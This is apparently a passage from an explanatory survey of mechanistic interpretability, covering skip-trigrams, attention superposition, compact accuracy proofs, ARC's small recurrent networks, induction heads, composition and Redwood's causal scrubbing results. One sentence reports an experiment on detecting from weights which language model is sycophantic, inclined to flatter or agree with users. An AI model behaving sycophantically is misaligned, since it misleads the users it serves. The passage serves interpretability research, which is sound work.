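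Shlegeris doubts that researchers can understand models without knowing facts about their data, because a model's internals are so closely tied to those facts. Olah wants explanations that also hold for unusual inputs, because he cares about whether models are safe on them. In Anthropic's early days, he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and a partial explanation began to emerge. That explanation failed when he returned to the full range of training text, where the components he had identified were often mainly doing other things. He accepted, though, that calling a skip-trigram such as "keep … in bay" a bug requires some knowledge of what normal text is like.

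There is little evidence from trained language models. Participants in REMIX, a Redwood research programme, tested how well bigrams and skip-trigrams approximate a one-layer model. According to Shlegeris's summary, these patterns describe the model "somewhat but not excellently".

### Patterns spread over several heads

Shlegeris set his weights by hand, though he thought training would probably find something similar. Greenspan and Wynroe later trained a one-layer, two-head model on a related task, where the answer depended on which two of the numbers 1 to 4 appeared earlier in the sequence. The two numbers could come in either order and could be the same. The model did learn to use the competition.

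In the trained model, one head attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other head's order was 1, 4, 3, 2. Suppose the numbers are 3 and 4. The first head attends to 3, which can only happen if there is no 2, so it raises the answers for 3 paired with 1, 3 or 4. The second head attends to 4, which rules out a 1, so it raises the answers for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. The only answer that both heads raise is the one for 3 and 4. Neither head's OV table gives the answer by itself, and interpreting the tables requires knowing each head's attention order.

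This work followed a toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), which raised the possibility of attention-head superposition, where a model spreads patterns over several heads because it has too few to give each pattern its own. The toy task used skip-trigrams that share a source token, as the two "keep" phrases do. A later analysis of a two-head version found a simpler explanation. One head raised the answer that would be right if the shared source token were present, and the other cancelled that increase when the token was absent. One critic objected that the task needs only two heads, so the model wasn't squeezing extra patterns into them. In the critic's view, the researchers had seen superposition because they expected one head per skip-trigram.

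In January 2024, the Transformer Circuits Thread described a different toy model that gives better evidence for attention superposition. The researchers generated five artificial heads with sparse attention and sparse OV weights, and trained a model with fewer heads to reproduce their combined output. The geometry of the result strongly resembled that of features in superposition. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues say in *Progress on Attention* (2025), a report of preliminary results, that this toy model was part of the reason Anthropic's interpretability team prioritized attention superposition.

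If large models also spread a pattern across several heads, a single head's tables may show only part of it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has tried to address this by decomposing the weights without treating heads as units. Its method split the 24 weight matrices of one network into about 10,000 parts. The company says some of these parts form recognisable attention algorithms, such as attending to the previous token.

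### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation can sound convincing and still omit something important, such as the role of B above. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues tested explanations more strictly by using them to prove how accurate a model is.

Researchers trained 151 one-layer, one-head attention-only models, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head solves the task by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever it attends to. In the QK table, increasing a number by 1 adds about 1.24 to its attention score, almost regardless of the current token, so 50 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 49. In the OV table, attending to a number raises its logit by about 21.7 more than it raises the other logits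 on average.

Under these averages, for the sequence 12, 50, 49, 3, the head gives 50 about 77% of its attention and 49 about 23%. The logit of 50 then exceeds that of 49 by (0.77 − 0.23) × 21.7, or about 12. For the sequence 50, 49, 49, 49, the three 49s together get 47% of the attention, and the lead shrinks to about 1.5. With a lead that small, minor effects that the explanation ignores could matter.

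Standard tests supported the explanation. When the researchers ablated the part of the QK table that depends on position, for example, average accuracy was 99.93%. But an ablation like this doesn't measure how much of the model's accuracy the explanation accounts for.

The simplest way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences. This gives the exact figure and requires no understanding of how the model works, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. The researchers measured a proof's length by the number of operations it takes. To shorten the proof, they simplified parts of the model and assumed that whatever they had left out would hurt the model's accuracy as much as possible. This is a kind of ablation that replaces the omitted parts with their worst possible values instead of zero or an average. If the right answer still scores highest on a sequence,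 the proof can count that sequence as correct.

| Type of proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of the QK table | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The names refer to how fast the work grows with the size of the vocabulary. The cubic proof uses the path expansion and the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If the model is right on every sequence made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other number, it must also be right when the other positions contain a mixture, so there is no need to check sequences of four different numbers. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than 5 percentage points.

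The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. They check two numbers at a time and assume the worst case for the third. This saves another factor of 16 but loses 25 points.

The bound depends heavily on how one computes the worst case. Suppose one part of the calculation depends on the numbers x and y, and another on y and z. Finding the worst case for each part separately takes little compute, but it allows y to have a different value in each part, which can't happen. The researchers reduced this problem by moving the average effect of y from the second part into the first. Without this step, the 70.2% bound falls to 34.9%.

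The gap between the 70.2% bound and 99.92% measures how much of the model's accuracy the shorter proof doesn't account for, not how often the model is wrong. Models whose QK tables were closer to the simple pattern tended to get tighter bounds from proofs of the same length, so the bound measures how well an explanation fits a particular model.

The main obstacle to doing this for larger models is noise. The QK table is a product of four matrices, each of which is close to a simple pattern plus a small error. In the actual product the errors mostly don't reinforce each other, but nobody had a short explanation of why. Without that explanation, a proof has to allow for the worst combination of errors, and the bound is then too loose to be useful. The researchers also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about the OV table. Their models had no MLP layers or layer normalisation.

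These proofs also required a person to write a new argument for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this using a crosscoder, a tool that describes a model's activity at many layers with a single list of features. On a small model that writes stories, the method gave a meaningful bound for an individual MLP layer but not for the whole model. The proof treats each neuron as responding to one dominant feature, but on average that feature made up only 30% of the neuron's total feature input. Changing how the crosscoder was trained raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

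### 10, 32 and 432 parameters

Even very small networks can be hard to analyze this way. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, January 2026) released a set of models, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights), that Hilton and others had been studying at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. The largest model the group thought it "more-or-less" fully understood has 32 parameters. The next largest it had seriously studied has 432, and the group failed to understand it fully.

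For ARC, explaining a model means estimating its loss, or in practice its accuracy, by deduction from its structure rather than by testing it on examples. One test of such an estimate is whether it is as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation. This is a demanding test because, for a model that is right 95.3% of the time, 10,000 random trials typically estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

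The other test is surprise accounting, which Hilton set out in 2024. An outcome with probability p has −log₂ p bits of surprise, so finding that a weight is positive when either sign was equally likely adds one bit. The total is the surprise of every fact the explanation relies on, plus any surprise that remains about the model's accuracy given the explanation. Hilton counts a model as fully understood if this total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model. Selecting one option out of 2⁴⁰, for instance, takes 40 bits. If the total is higher, something that training produced still looks like a coincidence under the explanation.

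Hilton analyzes recurrent networks, not transformers. The networks read one number at a time and update an internal state, and their task is to give the position of the second-largest number.

The smallest model has 10 parameters and takes two numbers as input. The plane of possible inputs is divided into several wedges, and the model's output is a linear function of the two numbers within each wedge. Checking each wedge shows that the line where the model switches answers nearly coincides with the line where the two numbers are equal. The model's mistakes fall in the thin slivers between these lines, which contain about one input in 13,000. The total surprise is about 40 bits, which Hilton thinks plausibly matches the amount of optimisation.

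The 32-parameter model takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. For this model, the group used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every case, and the resulting estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling.

The 432-parameter model has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. Checking every case is no longer practical, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps. But parts of the network are easy to interpret. When it reads a number x, two of its neurons, u and v, update approximately as follows:

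new u = ReLU(u + v)

new v = ReLU(x − u − v)

The new sum is u + v plus any amount by which x exceeds it, so it equals the larger of u + v and x. Together the two neurons track the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Other neurons compute the largest number with one of the recent ones left out. The group used the same idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that was 99% accurate, but the group could not use its understanding of the trained network to get a good estimate of that network's accuracy.

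Keane was one of several readers who took up the problem. He sorted most of the neurons into groups, including "comparators" and "wave neurons", and found that accuracy rose to 100% when he set every input except the two largest to zero. Ablating almost any neuron hurt performance badly. He could describe much of what the network was doing, but this falls short of deducing its 95.3% accuracy from the weights. Hilton wrote that matching the efficiency of sampling on this model would be a major research breakthrough.

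Results for recurrent networks don't show how hard it would be to understand a one-layer transformer of the same size. But large language models do the same tasks easily, and Hilton argues that anyone who hopes to understand those models fully should first be able to understand networks this small.

### A language model reads the weights

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell from a network's raw weights what it had learned to do. They gave Astra 17,253 weights as text, with no tools, and asked which game the network played. Astra answered Breakout, with 99% confidence. The network has 40 times as many weights as the one that defeated ARC.

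Astra also identified the other three networks in the experiment, which played Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway on a small grid. The task does not require the strongest models. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave three of the same prompts to a model small enough to run on a laptop, and it answered all three correctly after thinking for about an hour on each.

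The task is easier than it sounds because, as Goedecke (2026) noted in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, the network's inputs correspond directly to squares of the grid and have labels such as "agent" and "moving objects". He used three lines of Python to map which squares the first layer was most sensitive to. For Breakout, the "agent" squares form a horizontal line at the bottom, where the paddle moves, and for Pac-Man the map shows the maze. Astra had to do this without running code, which is impressive mental arithmetic, but it may be closer to recognising a picture than to following a computation. Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, found that Astra could also identify a jack of spades from a plain list of colour values, without knowing the width of the image.

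More importantly, naming a network's task is a much weaker kind of understanding than ARC wants. Everyone who studies the 432-parameter model knows that it finds the second-largest number, but explaining why it succeeds 95.3% of the time is hard. Similarly, we can't tell from the answer "Breakout" how well the network plays or when it will miss the ball.

In another experiment in the same report, a network of about 172,000 weights controlled a car that had to back up before jumping over a strip. The car failed in all 256 attempts. Astra saw the weights and a recording of one failure, then changed 3.5% of the weights, and the car succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. This is hard to explain unless Astra had worked out something about what those weights do, though it was a single edit to a single network. Honnibal (2026), in *'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*,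 pointed out that Astra worked from raw weights without tools only on small networks like these. Astra could write and run Python in every experiment on a language model.

In one of those experiments, Astra had to find the copying heads in three small transformers that predict text one character at a time, without seeing the models' input and output layers. According to Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, it used the technique that Elhage and colleagues published in 2021, and its list matched the heads' measured behaviour exactly in all three models. But it failed all four times when it had to tell from the weights which of two larger language models was sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter users or agree with them. When the researchers also let it see attention patterns on texts of its choice, it picked the right model in all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time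 in eight.

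## The two-layer attention-only model and the induction head

A copying head in a one-layer model doesn't use the order of the earlier words. A model with a second attention layer can use the fact that "Smith" came directly after the first "Doctor". Heads in the second layer read the residual stream after the first layer's heads have added to it, so they can use what those heads wrote. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. Without it, a two-layer model would be equivalent to a one-layer model with more heads.

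Attention heads don't have to compose. Each one works in a small part of the residual stream, so two heads can easily have no effect on each other.

### Three kinds of composition

A head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream, and an earlier head can affect any of them. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2021 paper, illustrates this in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in".

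In Q-composition, an earlier component changes the query, so the context of the current token affects where the head attends. At "in", an earlier component might have recorded that "located" came just before, which makes a place name likely to come next. In K-composition, an earlier component changes the key, so the context of the earlier token affects whether the head attends to it. An earlier component might have marked "Tower" as the last token of a proper name. In V-composition, an earlier component changes the value, which affects what the head moves but not the attention weights. If an earlier component has added "is in Paris" to the residual stream at "Tower", the head can carry that information to "in".

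Path expansion separates these cases. If x_i is the residual stream at position i after the first layer, the attention score of a second-layer head from position i to position j is

score_ij = x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j

If the first layer has 12 heads, x_i and x_j are each a sum of 13 parts, the embedding and one part per head. Multiplying them out gives 169 terms. One term uses only the embeddings and is the same QK table as in a one-layer model. Of the rest, 12 involve a first-layer head only on the query side (Q-composition), 12 only on the key side (K-composition), and 144 on both sides.

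The logits of a two-layer model also expand into a sum of terms, and with 12 heads in each layer there are 169 of them. One is the direct path and 24 pass through a single head, as before. The other 144 pass through a first-layer head and then a second-layer head, which is called V-composition.

### The induction head, step by step

Elhage and colleagues found that small two-layer models used composition mainly to form what they named induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, given the sequence A B C A, it predicts B.

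Suppose the text is "Doctor Smith and Doctor", with one token per word. In the Anthropic models, a special start token comes before every text. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it, based on position alone. It copies the token there into a separate part of the residual stream, so the copy doesn't mix with the current token's embedding.

| Position | Token | Token copied by the previous-token head | Induction head's score from position 4 |
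|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | – | 5 |
| 1 | Doctor | (start) | 0 |
| 2 | Smith | Doctor | 10 |
| 3 | and | Smith | 0 |
| 4 | Doctor | and | 0 |

The induction head, in the second layer, computes its query from the current token, "Doctor", but its keys from the copied tokens, so each key represents the token before its position. The query matches the key at "Smith", which represents "Doctor", but not the key at the first "Doctor", which represents the start token. With these invented scores, softmax gives "Smith" 99.3% of the attention.

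The head takes its value from the embedding of "Smith". Its OV weights are those of an ordinary copying head, so it raises the logit of "Smith". If the value came from the copied token instead, the head would wrongly raise the logit of "Doctor".

When no key matches, the head attends mostly to the start token. At position 3, for example, "and" has not occurred before, so the start token gets 98% of the attention. Its value vector is small, so the head adds almost nothing.

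In the formula for the scores, all of this comes from one K-composition term. If the previous-token head p gives all its attention to the position before, the term is

t_i^T (W_E^T W_Q^T W_K W_O^p W_V^p W_E) t_(j−1)

This formula ends in t_(j−1), where the one-layer formula ended in t_j. The matrix in brackets is again a table with a row and a column for every token. If its diagonal entries are large, a token attends strongly to any position that comes right after another copy of itself.

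A head in a one-layer model that completes "R" with "alph" after an earlier " Ralph" must store a separate association for each name. An induction head applies the same rule to any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Elhage and colleagues expected this to make it more reliable on unusual text. It also allows more confident predictions, because the head uses what followed the same token earlier in the text.

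A model can also build an induction head using what Nanda calls pointer arithmetic. In the example, a first-layer head would attend from the second "Doctor" to the first and copy its position, 1. A second-layer head would use that position in its query, add one by rotating the sine and cosine waves that encode it, and attend to position 2. This is Q-composition, and it requires position vectors that a head can copy. The Anthropic models can't use this method because their position vectors never enter the values. GPT-2 could use either method. Nanda reports that models with GPT-2's kind of position vectors form induction heads less easily, and guesses that having two ways to form them weakens the training signal for both.

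### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the attention score from one position to another depends only on the two tokens and their positions. The vector that the first layer reads at "Smith" contains no information about the "Doctor" that came before it.

Induction predicts B after the text A B C D A, and D after C B A D A. Both texts end in A and have B and D in the same positions, so B and D each get the same score from a one-layer head in both texts. The other tokens can change how much attention B and D get in total, but not the ratio between them, so the head can't attend mostly to B in the first text and mostly to D in the second.

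Two heads could still get both texts right by using the competition for attention that Shlegeris described. One head would attend to B unless an A at position 3 drew its attention away. The other would attend to D unless there was an A at position 1. The argument about scores therefore doesn't prove that one layer can't perform induction. A large enough one-layer model can do it on short texts, so the important question is how large the model has to be.

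Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that the required size grows in proportion to the length of the text. In their version of the task, the model has to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. Suppose a one-layer transformer with h heads, embedding dimension m and p bits of precision per number does this correctly for all texts of length n over three symbols. Then

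h × m × p ≥ c × n

for some constant c greater than zero. With two layers, the number of heads and dimensions can stay fixed as the text gets longer, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to log n (as long as there are no more distinct tokens than positions). Doubling the length of the text doubles the size that the bound requires of a one-layer model, but a two-layer model needs only a few more bits per number.

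The proof turns the model into a way of sending messages. Alice has a string of k bits, say 1, 0, 1, 1, and Bob wants to know one of them. Alice can send only one message, and she doesn't know which bit Bob wants. Her message must be at least k bits long, because if it were shorter, two different strings would lead to the same message, and Bob would get a wrong answer for one of them wherever they differ.

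Alice and Bob now write a text together. Bob puts a "?" in front of the bit he wants and a 0 in front of each of the others, and the text ends with another "?":

0 **1** 0 **0** ? **1** 0 **1** ?

Alice's bits are in bold. The final "?" appears once earlier, followed by Alice's third bit, so a model that performs induction outputs 1, the bit Bob wants to know.

Bob can work out this output without seeing Alice's bits. Each head's output at the final "?" is a weighted average of values over all positions. Alice and Bob both know the last token is "?", so they know the query. Alice can compute the weighted average over her own positions, along with their total weight before normalisation, and send Bob these m + 1 numbers for each head. Bob combines them with the same quantities for his own positions. The message takes h × m × p bits, up to a constant factor, and Bob can recover whichever bit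 he wants from it. It must therefore contain at least k bits, where k is about half the length of the text.

This strategy doesn't work with a second layer. The previous-token head copies Bob's tokens onto the positions after them, so the second-layer keys at Alice's positions depend on tokens that she can't see.

The theorem covers more than attention-only models. It holds for any functions that produce the queries, keys and values from token and position, and for any function that turns the result into an output, so adding an MLP layer after the attention would not change the bound. But the bound is weak at practical sizes. A model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16-bit numbers has an h × m × p of about 147,000, while a text of 2,048 tokens can encode only about 1,000 of Alice's bits. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out induction in the one-layer models that Anthropic trained. The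 evidence against it comes from training. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two layers, and Sanford and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on an induction task that two-layer transformers could learn.

Similar arguments apply to other tasks. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that a one-layer transformer also has to grow with the length of the text to recognise correctly nested brackets. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two-layer transformers, by contrast, can represent induction heads that match the last k tokens, for any k.

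### Evidence from a trained model

To find out which heads in a trained two-layer model compose, Elhage and colleagues multiplied their weights. If a second-layer head computes its keys from the directions that a first-layer head writes to, the product of the two heads' matrices is large. They measured K-composition as

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_QK is W_Q^T W_K for the second-layer head, W_OV is W_O W_V for the first-layer head, and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. Similar ratios measure Q- and V-composition.

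In the published diagram, which contained an error discussed below, the only significant composition was K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads. The first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the one two back. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, the second-layer heads often attended to an earlier copy of the token that came next, for example within names that the tokeniser splits, such as "Dursley".

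One paragraph of a famous book is weak evidence, because the model might have learned which pieces of a name go together. The researchers therefore drew tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times, so that knowing which tokens tend to follow which would not help the model. The second-layer heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. I think most readers would find this the most convincing of their tests, because it rules out the obvious alternative explanation.

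The attention patterns alone don't show that the mechanism is the one described above, so Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights. An induction head needs an OV table that copies and a K-composition table (the matrix in brackets above) that matches each token with itself. Both tables should have mostly positive eigenvalues. They plotted every head by how positive the eigenvalues of its two tables were, and all the induction heads fell in the extreme corner where both are positive.

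The researchers had picked out these heads for their large K-composition, but that doesn't make the eigenvalue evidence circular. A large norm doesn't determine the sign of the eigenvalues, and a table that made tokens avoid copies of themselves could have an equally large norm. The selection also didn't involve the OV tables. As in the one-layer model, though, positive eigenvalues show matching or copying only on average.

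In a small enough model, the mechanism is visible without any summary statistic. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer, 32 tokens and 32 positions. Each text listed item-label pairs and ended with one of the items, and the model had to predict that item's label. The table of first-layer scores between positions has one strong line just off the diagonal, so each position attends to the one before. In the second layer, the table that compares the current token with the token the first head copied has a strong line on the diagonal. Another diagonal, in the output weights, turns the token that the second head retrieves into the prediction. The other blocks of these tables are nearly empty, apart from some noise.

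They also analyzed a simplified version in which each layer's output is kept separate instead of being added to the residual stream. Under idealized assumptions, including weights that start at zero, they proved that training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the model's size. In experiments, only three of the 19 became large, one for each of the steps above. A model that could change only those three learned the task just as well, and slightly faster, so the three steps are sufficient for the task. But this model had to learn only induction, so the result doesn't show that models trained on ordinary text have equally clean circuits.

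### Virtual attention heads

When two heads compose through their values, the pair acts like an additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. Suppose a second-layer head at position 8 gives position 7 a weight of 0.9, and a first-layer head at position 7 gives position 6 a weight of 0.8. Through this route, the virtual head at position 8 gives position 6 a weight of 0.72. Two previous-token heads therefore combine into a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Similarly, a head that attends to the subject of a clause could combine with one that attends to the previous clause.

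The small version of GPT-2 has 144 ordinary heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, each of which could form a virtual head. Virtual heads could also suit small jobs, such as conveying whether a text is in the first or third person. Such a job may need far fewer than the 64 dimensions of an ordinary head, which would have to devote its only attention pattern to it.

The researchers saw no significant V-composition between individual heads in the two-layer model, but many weak virtual heads could still matter together. Ordinary ablation can't test this, because a virtual head is a term in the expanded formula and has no separate output to set to zero. Computing every term separately would be very slow. They instead ran the model several times:

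1. Run the model normally and record all the attention patterns.
2. Run it again with those patterns frozen. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. Only the direct path reaches the logits.
3. Run it with the same frozen patterns, save each head's new output, and add the output saved in the previous run. In that run every head read only the embeddings, so this adds exactly the terms that pass through a single head.
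4. Repeat step 3. The saved outputs of the second-layer heads now include what they read from the first layer, so this adds the virtual heads and completes the two-layer model.

The difference in loss between one run and the next measures how much each group of terms contributes. The virtual heads contributed only a little, though Elhage and colleagues speculated that they might matter much more in larger models. Among the single-head terms, those in the second layer were the most worth studying.

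This procedure does not measure Q- and K-composition, because the frozen patterns already include their effects. The previous-token head can contribute little to the logits directly and still be essential, since without it the induction heads would attend to the wrong places. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) shows how small the direct contribution of first-layer heads can be in a trained model that performs induction almost perfectly. When the researchers ablated the outputs of these heads while holding the second layer's attention patterns and values at their normal settings, accuracy fell from 99.99% to 99.98%. Earlier in training, the same ablation did more damage, perhaps because the first-layer heads were then helping through skip-trigrams.

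The example also shows how attention patterns can mislead. The induction head's attention pattern shows a strong link from the second "Doctor" to "Smith", which correctly explains the prediction, but it doesn't show that the link depends on the first "Doctor". Methods that measure importance by the gradient (how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly) can miss this dependence too, because when a head already gives "Smith" nearly all its attention, a slight change to the key has almost no effect.

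### The corrected diagram

After publication, Elhage and colleagues found a bug in the software that had computed the composition diagram. The software sped up calculations by moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other. This is valid for the trace and for non-zero eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm. Take

A = [0 1; 0 0] and B = [1 0; 0 0],

where a semicolon separates the rows. AB contains only zeros, so its norm is 0, but BA equals A and has a norm of 1. The eigenvalues of both products are all zero.

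For K-composition, the researchers meant to compute the norm of W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V, where the first two matrices belong to the second-layer head and the last two to the first-layer head. The software instead computed the norm of W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T or of W_V W_Q^T W_K W_O. These norms are large when the second-layer head computes its query from the same directions that the first-layer head copies from, as happens in an induction head, which compares the current token with a copied one. The faulty measure therefore highlighted induction heads and hid most other composition.

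The corrected diagram still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens. The claim that all the significant composition came from a single first-layer head was therefore wrong, and the simplest version of the mechanism doesn't fully describe those two induction heads. The model also contains more composition than the researchers had thought, which weakens the paper's suggestion that most of the other heads only add skip-trigrams.

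The bug affected no other diagram. The tests on random tokens and the eigenvalue results still hold, and so does the finding that virtual heads matter little, because the researchers had also tested it by measuring the loss.

A head that attends to several recent tokens can help when the current token has occurred more than once. *Induction head circuits for longer sequences* studies another two-layer attention-only model, on texts of random tokens of the form

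A X B … C X D … A X

Both B and D have followed X, so matching X alone isn't enough to choose between them. The model gave B a probability of 6.5% and D 1.3%, so it also used the A before the final X. To do this, an induction head has to match the token one place before X with the token two places before B, which requires Q-composition as well as K-composition. The model has a previous-token head and another first-layer head that spreads its attention over the last four or five tokens, attending most strongly to the token two back.

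B's advantage shrank as more tokens separated A and B. B's logit exceeded D's by 2.65 when the repeated sequence was three tokens long, as above, by 1.37 at four tokens, and by 0.32 at five. At six, D's logit was slightly higher, which is consistent with the limited reach of the first-layer head.

Activation patching supported this explanation. The corrupted prompt had C in place of the final A, which made D the right answer. Both first-layer heads mattered for sequences of three tokens, but for sequences of four and five, the head with the wider reach mattered most and the previous-token head mattered less. The wider-reaching head seems to record which tokens came recently but not their order, so it might cause errors when the same tokens recur in a different order.

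## Causal tests of circuits in small attention-only models

The eigenvalues and the test on random tokens support the standard account of induction heads, but they don't measure how much of a model's performance that account explains. In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed a way to measure this. The researcher states which parts of the model matter and what they represent, replaces everything else with values from other inputs, and checks how well the model still predicts.

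### How causal scrubbing works

A hypothesis consists of two graphs and a mapping between them. One graph represents the model's actual computation, with a node for each operation and an arrow wherever one operation feeds another. The other is the researcher's simplified version, and the mapping pairs each of its nodes with a node in the model's graph. Under the hypothesis, any unpaired part of the model is irrelevant.

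Redwood's example is a network that takes three numbers. Under the hypothesis, node A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, node B does the same for the second, and node D computes whether A or B is true. The third number and node C don't matter under this hypothesis. Take the input (5, 6, 7). If the hypothesis is right, a researcher can replace A's output with its output on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. The researcher can't do the same for B, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 isn't. C's output can come from any input.

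Causal scrubbing makes all these swaps at once. It works backwards from the output, drawing new random inputs at each step, so a single run can mix pieces of many inputs. Redwood Research also tried it on a small transformer that classifies whether parentheses are balanced, where one run combined up to 51 inputs. Two partial hypotheses about that model scored 88% and 84%, and the hypothesis that combined them scored 72%. A more detailed hypothesis allows more swaps, so it has more chances to fail.

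The replacement values come from other inputs because zeros or averages would test a different claim. Later layers may rely on a head's output having its usual size and spread, even if it contains nothing useful about the current text. A value from another text keeps those properties and removes only the connection to the right answer.

The score is

loss recovered = 100% × (L_base − L_scrubbed) / (L_base − L_model)

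where L_model is the model's normal loss and L_scrubbed is its loss after the swaps. L_base is the loss when the behaviour under study is gone. For the parentheses model, this was the loss with the right answers shuffled at random. If L_model is 2.0, L_base is 3.0 and L_scrubbed is 2.4, the hypothesis recovers 60%. The score can exceed 100%, if the swaps happen to improve the model, or fall below zero.

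### Induction heads

In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the Redwood team studied a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They used attention patterns to identify two induction heads in the second layer and a previous-token head in the first. They tested the model on web text, at tokens after which repetition usually helps predict the next token. They did not check whether repetition gave the right answer in each case.

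When the two induction heads ran on an unrelated text while the rest of the model ran normally, the loss rose by 0.053, from 0.160 to 0.213. The hypotheses had to explain this increase.

The simplest hypothesis was the standard account, in which the induction heads compute their queries and values from token embeddings alone, and their keys from a previous-token head that always looks exactly one token back. It recovered 35%, leaving a loss of about 0.194. The team then refined it step by step. The middle columns of this table show the score when the hypothesis applies to only one of the induction heads' three inputs.

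| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplify three of those heads and scrub the fourth again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
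| Allow for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first refinement accounts for the attention that many first-layer heads give to the current token. This changes the token's vector in a predictable way, and the induction heads' weights have probably adapted to it. Under this hypothesis, variation in first-layer attention from text to text still doesn't matter.

Using three tokens allows longer matches. The tokeniser splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so at a second "urs" the model can match the preceding "D" as well as the "urs" itself to their earlier occurrences.

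The next gain came from three first-layer heads that often attend almost entirely to copies of the current token. At the last "Democratic" in one passage, one such head attended to every "Democratic" so far. Because all the copies have the same embedding, the head's output is the same as if it had attended only to the current token. But its attention pattern depends on where the copies are, so a pattern from another text puts the attention in the wrong places. Leaving these heads and the previous-token head untouched raised the score to 91%, but didn't explain much about the four heads. The team therefore tested a stronger hypothesis, that for the queries the three heads can be treated as attending only to the current token, and it scored 86%.

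The previous-token head also departs from its usual behaviour in some cases. The tokeniser splits the curly apostrophe in "I've" into two tokens, and from "ve" the head skips both of them and attends to "I". It also behaves unusually just after "a" or "an", and when the current token is "to" or a full stop. The last hypothesis sorts positions into typical and atypical, and the test swaps attention patterns only within each group. The team called this rule "clearly somewhat wrong", because the head does different things at different atypical positions, but it raised the score to 89%.

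These hypotheses specify where the induction heads get their information, but mostly not what they do with it. Apart from the rule about exceptions, each node in the simplified graph computes whatever the model's own node does. The 76% score therefore shows that the last three tokens matter. The heads plausibly use them to find longer matches, but the experiment didn't test this separately.

The team also thought the heads probably do more than induction. One of the first-layer heads that attend to copies also attends from "GOP" to "Democratic" and "Party". This may support a looser kind of induction, in which seeing A followed by B makes the model expect something similar to B after something similar to A. The hypotheses recovered less of the loss when the team measured it on all tokens instead of the selected ones.

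Some of the researchers behind Anthropic's later paper on induction heads roughly predicted the standard account's low score when the Redwood team described the experiment and asked them to guess the result. Chris Olah said he had always thought that induction heads could match longer sequences, and that the 2021 paper presented the one-token version as the minimal way to build one. He disliked seeing people cite the Redwood result as evidence against understandable structure in models. He compared it to learning that a neuron labeled a golden retriever detector actually responds to the floppy ears of several breeds, so that the label was wrong but the neuron still does one thing.

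This seems a fair reading of the table, because most of the refinements concern what determines where the heads attend. But the table can't show whether induction is the heads' main function, since the team chose tokens where induction is useful. Olah's evidence on that question was informal. He had looked at what such heads do on many random pieces of text, and he accepted that they might also have minor roles.

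### Completing a Python docstring

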